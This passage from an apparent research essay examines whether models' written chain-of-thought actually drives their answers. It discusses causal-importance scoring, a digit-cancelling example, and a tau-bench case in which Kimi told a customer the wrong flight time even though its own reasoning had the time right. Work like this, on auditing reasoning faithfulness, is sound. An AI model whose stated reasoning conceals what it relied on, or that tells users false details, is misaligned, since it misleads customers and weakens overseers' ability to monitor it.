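The score is also a limited measure of what causes the trained model's answer, because it is calculated with a frozen copy of the model from before training. It shows how much the original model's answer would depend on the order of the steps, and the trained model's answer might depend on that order more or less strongly. A clear but mistaken derivation can also score high, because it can lead to its answer as strongly as a correct one. And a sound solution with independent parts could score low, since their order doesn't matter.

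In general, rewarding the look of reasoning can change the text without changing what causes the answer.

### From a faulty argument to a false belief

These studies measure two things that can vary independently: whether the reasoning is sound, and whether it drives the answer.

| | The reasoning drives the answer | The reasoning does not drive the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | An ordinary correct solution | A correct derivation added to an answer that the model already had |
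| **Unsound** | The model cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | A miracle step, if the model remembered the answer |

Only the bottom left corner could contain success through false belief. Finding such cases requires both measures, because CoT-Pass@K distinguishes the rows and causal importance distinguishes the columns. Rewarding causal importance only when the answer is right could even favour the bottom left corner over the top right.

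Reasoning of that kind still might not be consistent enough to express a belief by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, since a model that cancels digits in one solution may never do so again. A model's text can also contradict itself. In one τ-bench run, Kimi told a customer that a flight left at 5 p.m., when the record gave 11 p.m. According to Cao and colleagues, Kimi's own reasoning had converted the time correctly. It is therefore far from clear that Kimi believed the flight left at 5 p.m., though the customer would have come to believe it.

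Conversely, an agent can follow every rule and describe every record correctly while relying on a mistake that it never writes down. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their audit would miss an agent that reached the correct output through flawed inference. They suggest also recording the agent's reasoning, but that would reveal the mistake only if the recorded reasoning showed what the agent had relied on.

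A better test would follow each success with a variation in which the suspected belief leads to a different result, as a soft packet does for Susie. After Kimi mixed up the bookings, one could run the same conversation with a customer whose Newark booking qualified for cancellation and whose Philadelphia booking did not. If Kimi cancelled the wrong trip, it would probably be because it had confused the two. If it checked the route first, the error in its earlier note would look more like a slip.

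Similarly, a model that has simplified 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes could be asked to simplify 13/39. If it relies on cancelling digits, it should answer 1/9. If it answers 1/3, it may already have had the answer 1/4 for the first fraction and written the cancellation without relying on it. It would be better to test several fractions, because the model may have memorized some of the answers.
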